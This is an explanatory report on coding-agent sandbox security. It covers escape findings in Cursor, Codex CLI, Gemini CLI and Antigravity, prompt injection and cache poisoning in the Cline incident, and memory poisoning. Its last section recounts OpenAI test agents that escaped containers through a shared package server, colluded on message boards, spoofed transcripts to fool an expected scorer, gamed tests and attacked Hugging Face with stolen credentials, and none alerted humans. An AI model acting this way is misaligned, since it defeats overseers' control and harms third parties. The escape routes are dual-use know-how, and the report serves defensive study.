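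A plain diff also omits new files that Git isn't tracking. Developers usually configure Git to ignore installed libraries and personal settings, so a reviewer could read every line of the diff and still miss a program that the agent had replaced.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

On July 20, 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven ways that coding agents could affect the host from inside their sandboxes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarizes the results for Antigravity, Cursor (a code editor), and two terminal agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

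| Product | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Mac features that the sandbox's rules didn't block | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The editor's task runner | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Cursor | The part of Cursor that runs hooks | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Python extension | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
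| Cursor | A Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A Git command that Codex exempted from the sandbox | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward for the researchers |
| Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | The Docker Engine on the host | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; Google said its documentation covered the risk |

Pillar sells software that monitors employees' computers, including for host programs that run what an agent wrote, so it gains if buyers conclude that vendors' sandboxes are not enough. But the vendors confirmed most of Pillar's findings by fixing the flaws or paying for the reports.

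Most of the demonstrations opened the calculator on a Mac. In several, the researchers typed the instructions to the agent directly. An attacker would have to hide them in something the agent reads, and the model might not comply. The demonstrations show that the sandboxes would not have stopped the attacks, but not how often an attack would succeed.

### Rules that block only the listed dangers

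Antigravity's Mac sandbox used Seatbelt with rules that allowed every operation not explicitly forbidden. macOS has so many services and ways of starting programs that a list of forbidden operations will almost certainly miss one. On Macs, the other three products blocked everything except what the agent needed. According to *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026), this closed the route that had worked on Antigravity.

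Google judged both Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit because they depended on social engineering or on a developer trusting a repository (a project's files and history) containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the flaws.

Google is right that several things have to go wrong. The hidden text has to reach the agent, the model has to follow it, and, for the task settings, the developer has to reopen the project. But developers reopen projects every day, and they often give agents repositories they haven't read. A sandbox exists largely for when the model follows bad instructions, so it seems odd to count that condition heavily in the sandbox's favor. The lower severity may be fair compared with other flaws Google has to fix, but it is a weak reason to leave these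 unfixed.

### Project settings that are really code

Cursor can read hook settings written for Claude Code, so teams don't have to write them twice. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that Cursor's sandboxed agent could create such a settings file itself. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the file's command outside the sandbox without asking the user. Cohen attributes the flaw to developers treating compatibility features as harmless and concentrating their security checks on the product's own settings. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that a malicious repository could also have supplied the file.

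The Python flaw involved the copy of the Python program, or the link to it, that Python projects often contain. Few people would think of this file as a setting. Cursor came with an extension that looked for these files and ran each one to find its version. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (2026), Lisichkin explains that the extension ran outside the sandbox, but the agent could replace the program that the extension would run. Pillar's article says that an official identifier was still pending, but NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* now supplies one and gives 3.1.2 as the first repaired version.

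The extension recognized a Python installation by the files in it, whatever the folder's name, so an agent could have made a new one anywhere near the top of the project. Cursor therefore could not have solved the problem by protecting the folders where Python programs are usually kept. Cursor's Git flaw came from the same kind of mistake. Its rules protected Git's records by looking for the usual directory name, but Git lets a project keep them under another name.

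### Commands trusted by name

Codex CLI kept a list of commands presumed harmless and ran them outside the sandbox without approval, so that the agent could look things up without stopping. The list included a Git command that normally just displays past changes but can write to a file when given certain options. Codex checked only the command's name. Fogel (2026) showed in *GitPwned* that the agent could use this command to change the project's Git settings, so that Git would start a program of an attacker's choosing when the developer next looked at a diff.

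OpenAI released a fix on February 4, 2026, four weeks after the report. According to an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now checks a Git command's options as well as its name and asks for approval unless the command is read-only. Codex had a related flaw in September 2025, when it based the sandbox's boundary on a working directory that the model had specified. In both cases, OpenAI's code used something the model wrote to determine whether the sandbox applied.

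The company that screens vulnerability reports for OpenAI could not reproduce Fogel's attack at first because the model refused the hidden instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the important question was what would stop the command when the model did comply. Nothing in this version of Codex would have stopped it. The refusals help estimate how often such an attack would work, but they are little evidence of the sandbox's quality.

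### The Docker socket

The Docker Engine receives its instructions through a socket, a connection point that appears to other programs as a kind of file. A program that can use the socket can make the engine start a container and specify what runs in it and which directories to mount there.

An agent's sandbox restricts the agent's process and any process it starts. The Docker Engine was already running, so those restrictions don't apply to it. If the agent can't open the developer's home directory but can use the socket, it can get the engine to open the directory instead. Access to a powerful service therefore effectively gives the agent the service's rights, unless the service checks who is asking and limits what they can request. The engine is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but it has far more authority.

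On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs containers in its own virtual machine and shares the user's files with that machine. Lisichkin found that an agent could use this arrangement to read and change the whole home directory, even though Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all blocked the agent from writing there directly. The attack required Docker Desktop and, for Cursor and Codex, a setting that gave the agent network access.

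Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three teams. Cursor rated the problem as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that it had not intended this behavior and paid for the report, but classified it as informational because, it said, Codex's current permission system blocks such sockets unless the user allows them. The Gemini CLI team said that its documentation already explained the risk. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* says that the issue has been resolved, and Pillar's summary marks it as fixed, but Lisichkin describes only Cursor's fix.

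OpenAI's answer is reasonable for anyone using the newer defaults. Documentation protects people less than defaults do, because a developer who turns on network access to download libraries may not realize that this can also let the agent reach Docker. Exempting Docker's command-line tool from Claude Code's sandbox also lets the agent reach Docker.

### What changes when the agent has its own virtual machine

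These products mostly restricted a process on the developer's own computer, so not every finding applies to an agent in a virtual machine with a shared project folder.

Project settings are as much of a problem with a virtual machine as with a process sandbox. If the mount is writable, the host's editor, Git and build tools read the agent's files.

The Docker socket is dangerous only if someone connects the guest to it or to a similar service. Docker's sandboxes avoid this by running their own engines, but Docker notes that when a local tool server starts a container, it uses the host's engine.

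Gaps in a list of forbidden Mac operations matter much less in a virtual machine, because programs in the guest make their requests to the guest's kernel rather than the Mac's. Gaps can still cause trouble if the designers protect the shared folder with a list of dangerous file names.

The risk from commands trusted by name depends on where they run. If the harness runs on the host and executes "safe" commands there, the flaw still applies. If they run in the guest, there is no exemption to abuse, but a command could still change Git settings in a writable mount, and Git on the host might later apply them.

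Gemini CLI had a flaw of this kind despite its container sandbox. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber reported in April 2026, in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, that the sandbox shared the user's main settings folder with write access, so code in the container could affect what Gemini CLI did when it next started on the host. Those settings applied wherever the user ran the program, so the danger extended beyond one project.

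### Settings that ran before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, many coding tools ask whether to trust the folder. This should protect against settings that arrive with a repository, but only if the tool waits for the answer before applying them.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a developer downloads a repository to review someone's proposed change, and its project settings contain a hook. Claude Code read those settings at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed all three problems by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before it reads or runs project settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

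Cursor's command-line agent had a similar flaw several months later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a repository could run commands outside the sandbox before Cursor asked the developer whether to trust it, even if the developer had switched the sandbox on. The flaw was in a feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working files. The security company Manifold reported it on July 20, 2026. Cursor changed the behavior three days later but then closed the report as having no security impact, which seems inconsistent with such a quick fix.

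Even when a tool asks for approval at the right moment, it may be unclear which later changes the approval covers. A developer might trust a folder on Monday, and an agent might change the folder's settings on Tuesday. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* objects that coding agents apply the earlier approval to such changes. OpenAI classified this as informational, and Google called it intended behavior. Asking again after every edit would cause approval fatigue. Asking again only when a command that runs automatically has changed would interrupt the developer much less often, and it would cover the files an agent is most able to misuse.

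### How well the defenses work

Docker recommends reviewing the agent's changes before running any of the modified code. This requires no setup and can catch mistakes as well as attacks. However, the developer has to check the right files in the right order, because opening the project in an editor to read the changes may start a task. In Fogel's demonstration, viewing a diff started the planted program. Anthropic's approval data also suggests that people won't read carefully after every session, so checking a short list of files that run automatically is more realistic than reading everything.

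Review is more reliable when the agent works in a separate clone. In Docker's clone mode, the developer receives only commits from the agent's copy. Commits don't include Git hooks or the copy's Git settings, so a diff can show everything that arrives. But the commits may well contain new build files or editor tasks, which the developer still has to read before merging. A Git worktree, an additional working folder with its own branch, doesn't offer the same protection. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes it as a way to keep tasks separate while the edits stay visible on the host, where the editor can act on them.

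Making executable settings read-only stops the agent from changing them. Claude Code does this for its own settings, but until version 2.1.2 its Linux sandbox had a gap, described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725*. The sandbox protected one settings file only if the file already existed when Claude Code started. Most projects didn't have that file, so an agent could create it and add commands that would run on the host the next time Claude Code started. Kalendarov and colleagues reported the gap on January 5, 2026, and Anthropic had fixed it by January 21.

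A list of protected files can also be incomplete, as Antigravity's was. Listing the few places where the agent may write would be safer, though Lisichkin expects that to interrupt ordinary work and considers it only a partial solution. The agent also has to edit some of these files to do its job. If a developer asks for a new library or a repaired build, the agent has to edit the build file, and the developer's tools will later run the instructions in it.

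The most thorough fix is to run helper programs under the same limits as the agent. The agent then gains nothing by writing a hook, because the hook can reach only what the agent could already reach. Nobody has to predict which file names are dangerous, either. Cohen recommends this fix for hooks or, as a simpler alternative, a dedicated approval that shows both the command and the file it came from. Docker already asks for this kind of approval when a sandbox's configuration file contains commands for the host.

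Some helpers would stop working under those limits, such as a hook that uses the developer's credentials to publish a package. And a vendor can confine only its own software. Cursor can restrict its hooks and extensions, but not the copy of Git that the developer uses in another window. Developers can avoid much of the remaining risk by building, testing and running the project inside the virtual machine, and using the host only to read the changes in a program that ignores project settings.

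## How do shared caches carry changes from one sandbox to another?

Building and testing inside a virtual machine keeps the agent's files away from the developer's tools, but the machine may still share a cache with other machines. A cache keeps copies of files that are slow to download or build so that later jobs can reuse them. If an agent can change one of those copies, the next job to use it may run the agent's code, even in a sandbox the agent cannot contact.

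### How a build cache works

A disposable sandbox starts without most of the libraries its project needs, so a shared cache saves a lot of time and bandwidth. Storage is cheap by comparison, at $2.80 a month for a full 50 GB cache according to GitHub's *cache action usage*.

GitHub Actions is a service that runs a project's automated jobs on temporary machines. A job typically uses the cache like this:

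1. The job works out a key, which is the name it will look for. In GitHub's example, the key combines the operating system's name with a fingerprint of the project's lockfile, a file that lists the exact version of every library.
2. If the cache has an entry with that key, the job copies the stored files to its own disk.
3. If it doesn't, the job may accept the newest entry whose key begins the same way, provided the project's developers allowed this.
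4. If there was no exact match and the job succeeds, it saves its own files under the key for later jobs.

A later job relies only on the cache's key, which shows that some earlier job saved files under that name, but not which job or what it saved. GitHub warns that "Cache contents are not signed or verified" and that a job may then run the files it restores.

On GitHub, a job can restore cache entries from its own branch (a separate line of development) and from the default branch, usually the project's main one, but not from a sibling branch. A bad entry on a side branch therefore affects few jobs, while one on the default branch can reach almost any job in the project.

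### Names that can change and addresses that can't

Most software refers to other software by name, such as "version 2.1", and whoever controls the name decides what it points to. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes a March 19, 2026 attack on users of the security scanner Trivy. The attackers changed 76 of the 77 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions to point to their own code. For about 12 hours, every project that asked for one of those versions by name ran that code.

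The alternative is to identify each cached file by an address computed from its content. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A job that requests a file by its fingerprint, and recomputes the fingerprint when the file arrives, can therefore detect and reject a substitute. An agent could still delete the file or add others.

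The fingerprint in GitHub's example cache key is computed from the lockfile, not from the libraries stored under that key. A clean set of libraries and an altered set can therefore have the same key if they go with the same lockfile. GitHub doesn't let anyone edit an existing entry, but entries expire, and a new entry can then use the old key for different files.

A checksum is a fingerprint of a file that somebody has recorded for later comparison. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since then, though the file may have been malicious from the start. Checksums also don't protect against anyone who can replace both the file and its checksum, which is often possible when the two are on the same server.

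Many lockfiles contain checksums for every library, and because the lockfile is part of the project, changes to it appear in a diff. If a package cache serves an altered library, the package manager will notice that the checksum is wrong and refuse to install it. This is good protection for downloads, but it has gaps:

- The package manager checks a library when it installs it. A cache of already installed files can bypass that check.
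- When a developer first adds a library, the lockfile records whatever the server supplied.
- An agent that can edit the project can usually edit the lockfile too.

### One bad sandbox among a hundred

Suppose an organization runs 100 sandboxes, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong during some period. With separate caches, each failure affects one sandbox, so an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 sandbox is affected.

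Now suppose that all 100 run an item from a shared cache that any of them can alter. All 100 stay safe only if none goes wrong, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. There is therefore about a 63% chance that all 100 are affected, and the average number affected is about 63. In general, for n sandboxes that each have a probability p of going wrong, sharing the cache raises the average number affected from np to n(1 − (1 − p)^n).

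| Arrangement | Average number affected | Chance that all 100 are affected |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cache for each sandbox | 1 | Practically zero |
| Ten caches, each shared by ten sandboxes | About 10 | Practically zero |
| One cache that a single sandbox can change | About 2 | 1% |
| One cache that every sandbox can change | About 63 | 63% |

The chance that at least one sandbox goes wrong is 63% in every row, but sharing changes how many others that sandbox affects. Sharing can also cancel out a large improvement in the agents. If each sandbox had only a 0.01% chance of going wrong, the fully shared cache would still produce about one affected sandbox on average, the same as separate caches with agents a hundred times more likely to go wrong.

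The calculation pessimistically assumes that a sandbox that goes wrong always alters the shared item, that every other sandbox runs the altered item, and that nobody notices in time. An agent that deletes its own project by mistake, for example, has gone wrong without altering the cache. But an attacker who controlled an agent might well target the cache.

It is also doubtful that agents fail independently, because they often use the same model and may read the same malicious web page. In the extreme case where either all 100 fail together or none does, the average is 1 with or without sharing. Real organizations probably fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

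### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an automated job in which Claude examined each new issue (a bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while examining it.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the job ran on a temporary machine and could write to issues and read the project's code, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache on the default branch with the job that built and published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly job held the credentials for publishing Cline, so anyone who could influence the agent might be able to obtain them through the cache.

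Those credentials could also publish the ordinary version. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), the marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied credentials to the publisher, not to a particular version of the extension. Cline's command-line program used a single package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, for both its nightly test releases and its ordinary ones. A maintainer had to approve ordinary releases, and the job that published them didn't use the cache, but neither precaution limited what an attacker could do with a credential stolen from the nightly job.

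Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness in late December and reported it to Cline on January 1. In every attempt on a private copy of the project, Khan got Claude to run an outsider's code through text in an issue. Khan doesn't describe testing the rest of the attack on Cline itself, but had used the same kind of cache poisoning in reports to other projects.

Someone else seems to have poisoned the cache. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matched the traces of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published for research. Khan couldn't tell whether the intruder had come in through the issue-reading agent, though that was the most obvious route.

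Cline didn't act on Khan's messages until February 9, when Khan published the findings. It then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. The next day, someone anonymously emailed Khan, claiming to have working publishing credentials, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials, but it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it used to check its work didn't list the exposed one.

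On February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous release, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no unauthorized releases of its editor extensions, which have far more users.

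Cline describes the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. That is a fair description of this incident, but whoever held the token could just as easily have published malware to the same users.

It is less certain how that person got the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, while Khan says only that this presumably happened. The earlier signs of cache tampering make that explanation likely, but neither Khan nor Cline traces the theft from start to finish.

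Cline removed the issue-reading agent and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm tokens with credentials issued for each run, and now tests whether revoked credentials still work. The cache change matters most for isolation, because other jobs, whether or not they use AI, can no longer affect the release job through a shared cache.

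### The same weakness without an AI agent

In May 2026, an attacker used a shared cache to compromise TanStack, which publishes popular JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions appeared within six minutes. No AI agent was involved. An automated job had run code from a stranger's pull request and given that code access to a cache that the release job later used.

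The damage spread to other companies, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems.

TanStack's case also shows the limits of one of Cline's repairs. Each new Cline release comes with a signed statement that links it to a particular source version and build. This helps expose a release that someone publishes from their own computer with a stolen token, but it doesn't help if the official build used poisoned files, because the statement will then be genuine. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, draws this lesson from TanStack and says a build service meeting its stricter isolation requirements would have prevented the attack.

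Since June 26, 2026, GitHub has given a job on the default branch read-only access to the cache if an outsider can trigger it, according to *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026). A job that starts whenever someone posts an issue, as Cline's did, could still read the shared cache but no longer change it.

The rule depends on what starts a job, so it can miss a job that starts another way but still reads untrusted material. If a project scheduled its issue-reading agent to run every morning, the agent would read the same public text but could still write to the cache, because scheduled jobs keep full access. GitHub has proposed a setting that would let projects choose write, read or no cache access for each job, which would cover this case if they used it.

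Other changes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. According to GitHub, npm publishers can now require a person to approve each release before it becomes available. GitHub's automatic update service waits at least three days before suggesting an ordinary new release. A project that relied on this service would probably never have received the bad version of Cline, which was available for only eight hours.

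### Shared skills

Docker's sandboxes can share a skills store, which works much like a cache. Each skill is stored under its name, and an agent in another sandbox can later load whatever instructions and scripts the store has under that name. Docker calls the store "a narrow exception to cross-sandbox isolation".

From version 0.37.0 of Docker Sandboxes, new sandboxes could write to the store by default, until Docker made read-only access the default in version 0.43.0. According to Docker's *Share agent skills*, updating the software doesn't change an existing sandbox's access, so an older sandbox with write access keeps that access until someone deletes and recreates the sandbox.

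An edit to an existing skill is immediately available in running sandboxes and remains after the developer deletes the sandbox it came from. The skill store doesn't run skills on the host by itself, so damage from a harmful edit may stay inside the sandboxes, but those sandboxes may have their own writable projects and network access.

Ordinary security checks are less useful for skills than for software packages. A developer might recognize a suspicious command in a script, but a skill can do harm with a plausible sentence, such as one telling agents to skip a particular test. A checksum would detect a later edit if somebody had recorded one for the approved version, but it couldn't show whether that version was sensible.

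### Memory between sessions

An agent's memory can carry instructions from one sandbox to a later one used by the same person. Suppose an agent summarizes a web page with hidden text saying where the user likes invoices sent. If the prompt injection succeeds, the agent saves this as one of the user's preferences. A month later, after that sandbox is gone, an agent in a new sandbox reads the saved preference and treats it as the user's own wish.

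Anthropic calls this memory poisoning and expects the risk to grow as agents keep more information between sessions. It applies the term to the memory feature, project files with standing instructions for Claude, mounted folders, and the saved state of agents that run for a long time or on a schedule. A malicious instruction in any of these loads again every time the agent starts.

Content addresses don't solve this, because memory is supposed to change. Anthropic suggests that agents will need good classifiers, programs that check for suspicious content, at the start of a session. A classifier should catch a note that tells the agent to send out passwords. The false invoice preference is harder to catch, because nothing in the note is suspicious without information about its source. Recording each memory's source would help, since a preference the user typed deserves more trust than one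 an agent picked up from a web page.

### What it costs to share less

The alternatives differ in who can write to the cache and how much work the sandboxes have to repeat.

| Arrangement | What an agent can do to other sandboxes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent can write | Change what they all run | Little, until something goes wrong |
| Agents can only read | Nothing through the cache, though it can read what they stored | A trusted job has to fill the cache, and missing items are slow |
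| One cache per trust level | Change what others at its own level run | Duplicate copies, and someone has to sort every job correctly |
| No sharing | Nothing through a cache | Every sandbox downloads and stores everything itself |

Read-only access is probably the best default for libraries, because agents still get most of the speedup. The drawback, as with GitHub's change, is that a job that loses write access keeps running but can't save what it downloaded, so the project needs another job, which outsiders can't trigger, to keep the cache up to date. A mistake in that job can affect everyone, so it has to be trustworthy. GitHub also warns projects not to store passwords or tokens in a cache, because anyone who can open a pull request can read its contents.

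Separate caches for each trust level suit organizations whose agents need to save their own results. The levels should reflect both what a job reads and what it can do. Cline's issue-reading agent read text from anyone on the internet, while its nightly job could publish software to all of Cline's users, so they belonged on different levels. Khan recommends going further by giving test releases their own package names and credentials, so that a failure in the nightly job can't affect the ordinary product.

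Sharing nothing makes the most sense for jobs that run rarely or hold valuable credentials. Khan advises against caches in release jobs, where "integrity is more important than saving a few minutes of build time". Docker's sandboxes don't share container images either, a choice Docker describes as "Wasteful. Worth it." Even a large operator can misjudge the trade-off between efficiency and security, as OpenAI did when a poisoned image cache became part of its July 2026 incident.

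One compromise is to keep a separate agent memory for each project. This would keep a false note from one project out of the others, but would cause some repetition.

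## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents shared a package server?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct connection to the internet, but all the containers installed software through one shared package server. Over three months, agents used that server to leave each other messages, reach the internet and store credentials they had found or stolen.

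OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they had found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but OpenAI set the dates the transcripts could cover. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

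### Separate containers and one shared server

OpenAI's research environment created a container for each training or test run of an agent. The container could include a shell, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, with stricter rules for some work. Some agents could fetch web pages through a caching service called WebCache, and others had no internet access.

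The containers got packages through Artifactory, a package cache made by JFrog. OpenAI ran it on its own machines and chose it over direct access to public registries to limit outside access and make installation more reliable.

Many agents logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them write to the server as well as read from it. Part of OpenAI's report calls the agents' credentials "reader credentials", while JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) mentions an "upload credential". If both terms refer to the same credential, some people at OpenAI may not have realized that agents could write with it. Artifactory also had network access that the containers lacked, because it was used to fetch things from outside. Wijk and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to stop users from seeing each other's activity.

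No container could contact another directly, but every container could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet and all the other containers.

### How the agents took over the server

The first file an agent is known to have written to the server dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

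Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this one, and over time the notes grew into a message board.

The agents did all of this with the credential OpenAI had given them. It permitted everything they did on Artifactory, so they didn't need a vulnerability. In Lampson's terms, the server was a storage channel.

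On May 26, agents drew partly on information from the message board to exploit a flaw in Artifactory and make it fetch pages from the internet for them. This made the server a confused deputy, because it used its own network access on behalf of agents that had none. The same day, in unrelated research, other agents went through WebCache and created a relay for their traffic on Hugging Face's site, using access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public.

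*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on June 11. The model had access to Artifactory and could read the messages earlier models had left there. OpenAI never intended to release the model, which later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

On June 26, agents used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag from the target program. Over the next few days, the agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server itself.

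### The outage and the rebuild

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. OpenAI's responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorized user, the agents' add-ons and changed settings. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable functions. A rebuilt server, without the old messages, came online early on July 6, and new research workloads no longer received the shared credential. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

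OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A few early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed, but just after midnight on July 8 (all times here are UTC), an agent reached a public website through it. By the end of that day, the agents also had new message boards.

The agents could now leave messages without saving files. On one early board, they requested web pages with made-up names from Artifactory, which stored the names in its cache. On the main board, they put their messages in directory names, which required only the permissions needed to install packages.

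This weakens the usual advice to give agents read-only access to a shared cache. If the cache stores whatever an agent requests and lets other agents see what it has stored, every request is also a small write. Lampson's leak through a read-only file works much the same way. A safer cache would hold only what a trusted job put there, or hide each agent's requests from the others.

Rebuilding the server removed the messages, but it couldn't undo the model's learned habit of looking for a place to leave them. OpenAI says the agents that set up the new board ran on a model it had trained while the old board and the unauthorized internet access existed.

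### Root on the virtual machine, but no internet

On July 9, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root access in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same later that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent got out anyway by exploiting Artifactory.

The second agent had gone from a confined process to administrator of a whole virtual machine, but that alone didn't get it onto the internet. The network controls evidently ran outside the machine, since root access inside it wasn't enough to switch them off. The agent got out through the connection to the package server that it had been given for routine installations.

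Agents don't seem to have needed root access to reach the internet. They had done so through Artifactory on July 8, before the first case OpenAI describes of an agent getting root on the virtual machine. Auditors who checked only the virtual machine and its firewall could have concluded that both were working. They would have been right about the firewall, but they would have missed that Artifactory could make connections on the agent's behalf. Lampson's rule of transitivity covers everything a confined program calls, so applying it would have led them to Artifactory immediately.

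Controlling the virtual machine gave agents some power over the record of their actions. Some replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found false results of various kinds in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. All of these false results were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

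OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. The investigators found no case of an agent changing earlier entries in its transcript. Keeping logs outside the guest therefore seems to have protected existing entries, but new entries could still be false if they depended on software the agent controlled.

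### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server leak its secrets when the server processed the file. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator access across several groups of machines.

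The agents ran commands on 41 servers, gained root on at least one, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They used an insecure application that someone was running on Modal, a cloud provider, as a base for the attack, but they did not break Modal's isolation between customers.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour.

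The board was a major reason so many agents took part. An agent that found a credential or a working method could share it with hundreds of others, who then didn't have to find their own.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

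### Why the agents kept looking

The agents were trying to pass their test. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Other unsolved tasks may just be very hard. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was in the first group, and its first message asked for ideas. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task will tend to use all the time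 it has.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the targets. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the agents spent much of their later effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, learning how to fool one.

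OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. The investigators sampled 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Their AI tools tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and many got both tags. Nobody had time to check these tags closely. Still, the investigators had the agents' reasoning as evidence, and the agents' long efforts to fake transcripts make little sense if they only wanted answers.

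Many agents recognized in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and a third vetoed this as social engineering, although agents on the board were already using stolen credentials. A handful considered telling a human what was happening, but none tried to.

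### What stayed on the server

Whatever an agent shared stayed on the server after its run ended and its container was deleted. The agent that had started the main board met a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it a file of its findings. The new agent then directed much of the work.

Two other things that agents left on Artifactory could have done more damage. Beginning on July 9, an agent used a flaw in the server's cache to store its own image under the name of a trusted container image. The agent was trying to get the target in its own test to load this image, which would have let it run any command on the target. OpenAI confirmed that the replacement worked but found no evidence that anyone ran the image. If OpenAI's systems had started or restarted a container that requested the image by name, they could have run the agent's version automatically.

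The other was the key that the rebuilt Artifactory used to sign access tokens. On July 13, agents gained control of the server and took the key. They left a copy in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in, along with what was needed to decrypt and use it. On July 19, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found this material and made themselves a new administrator credential.

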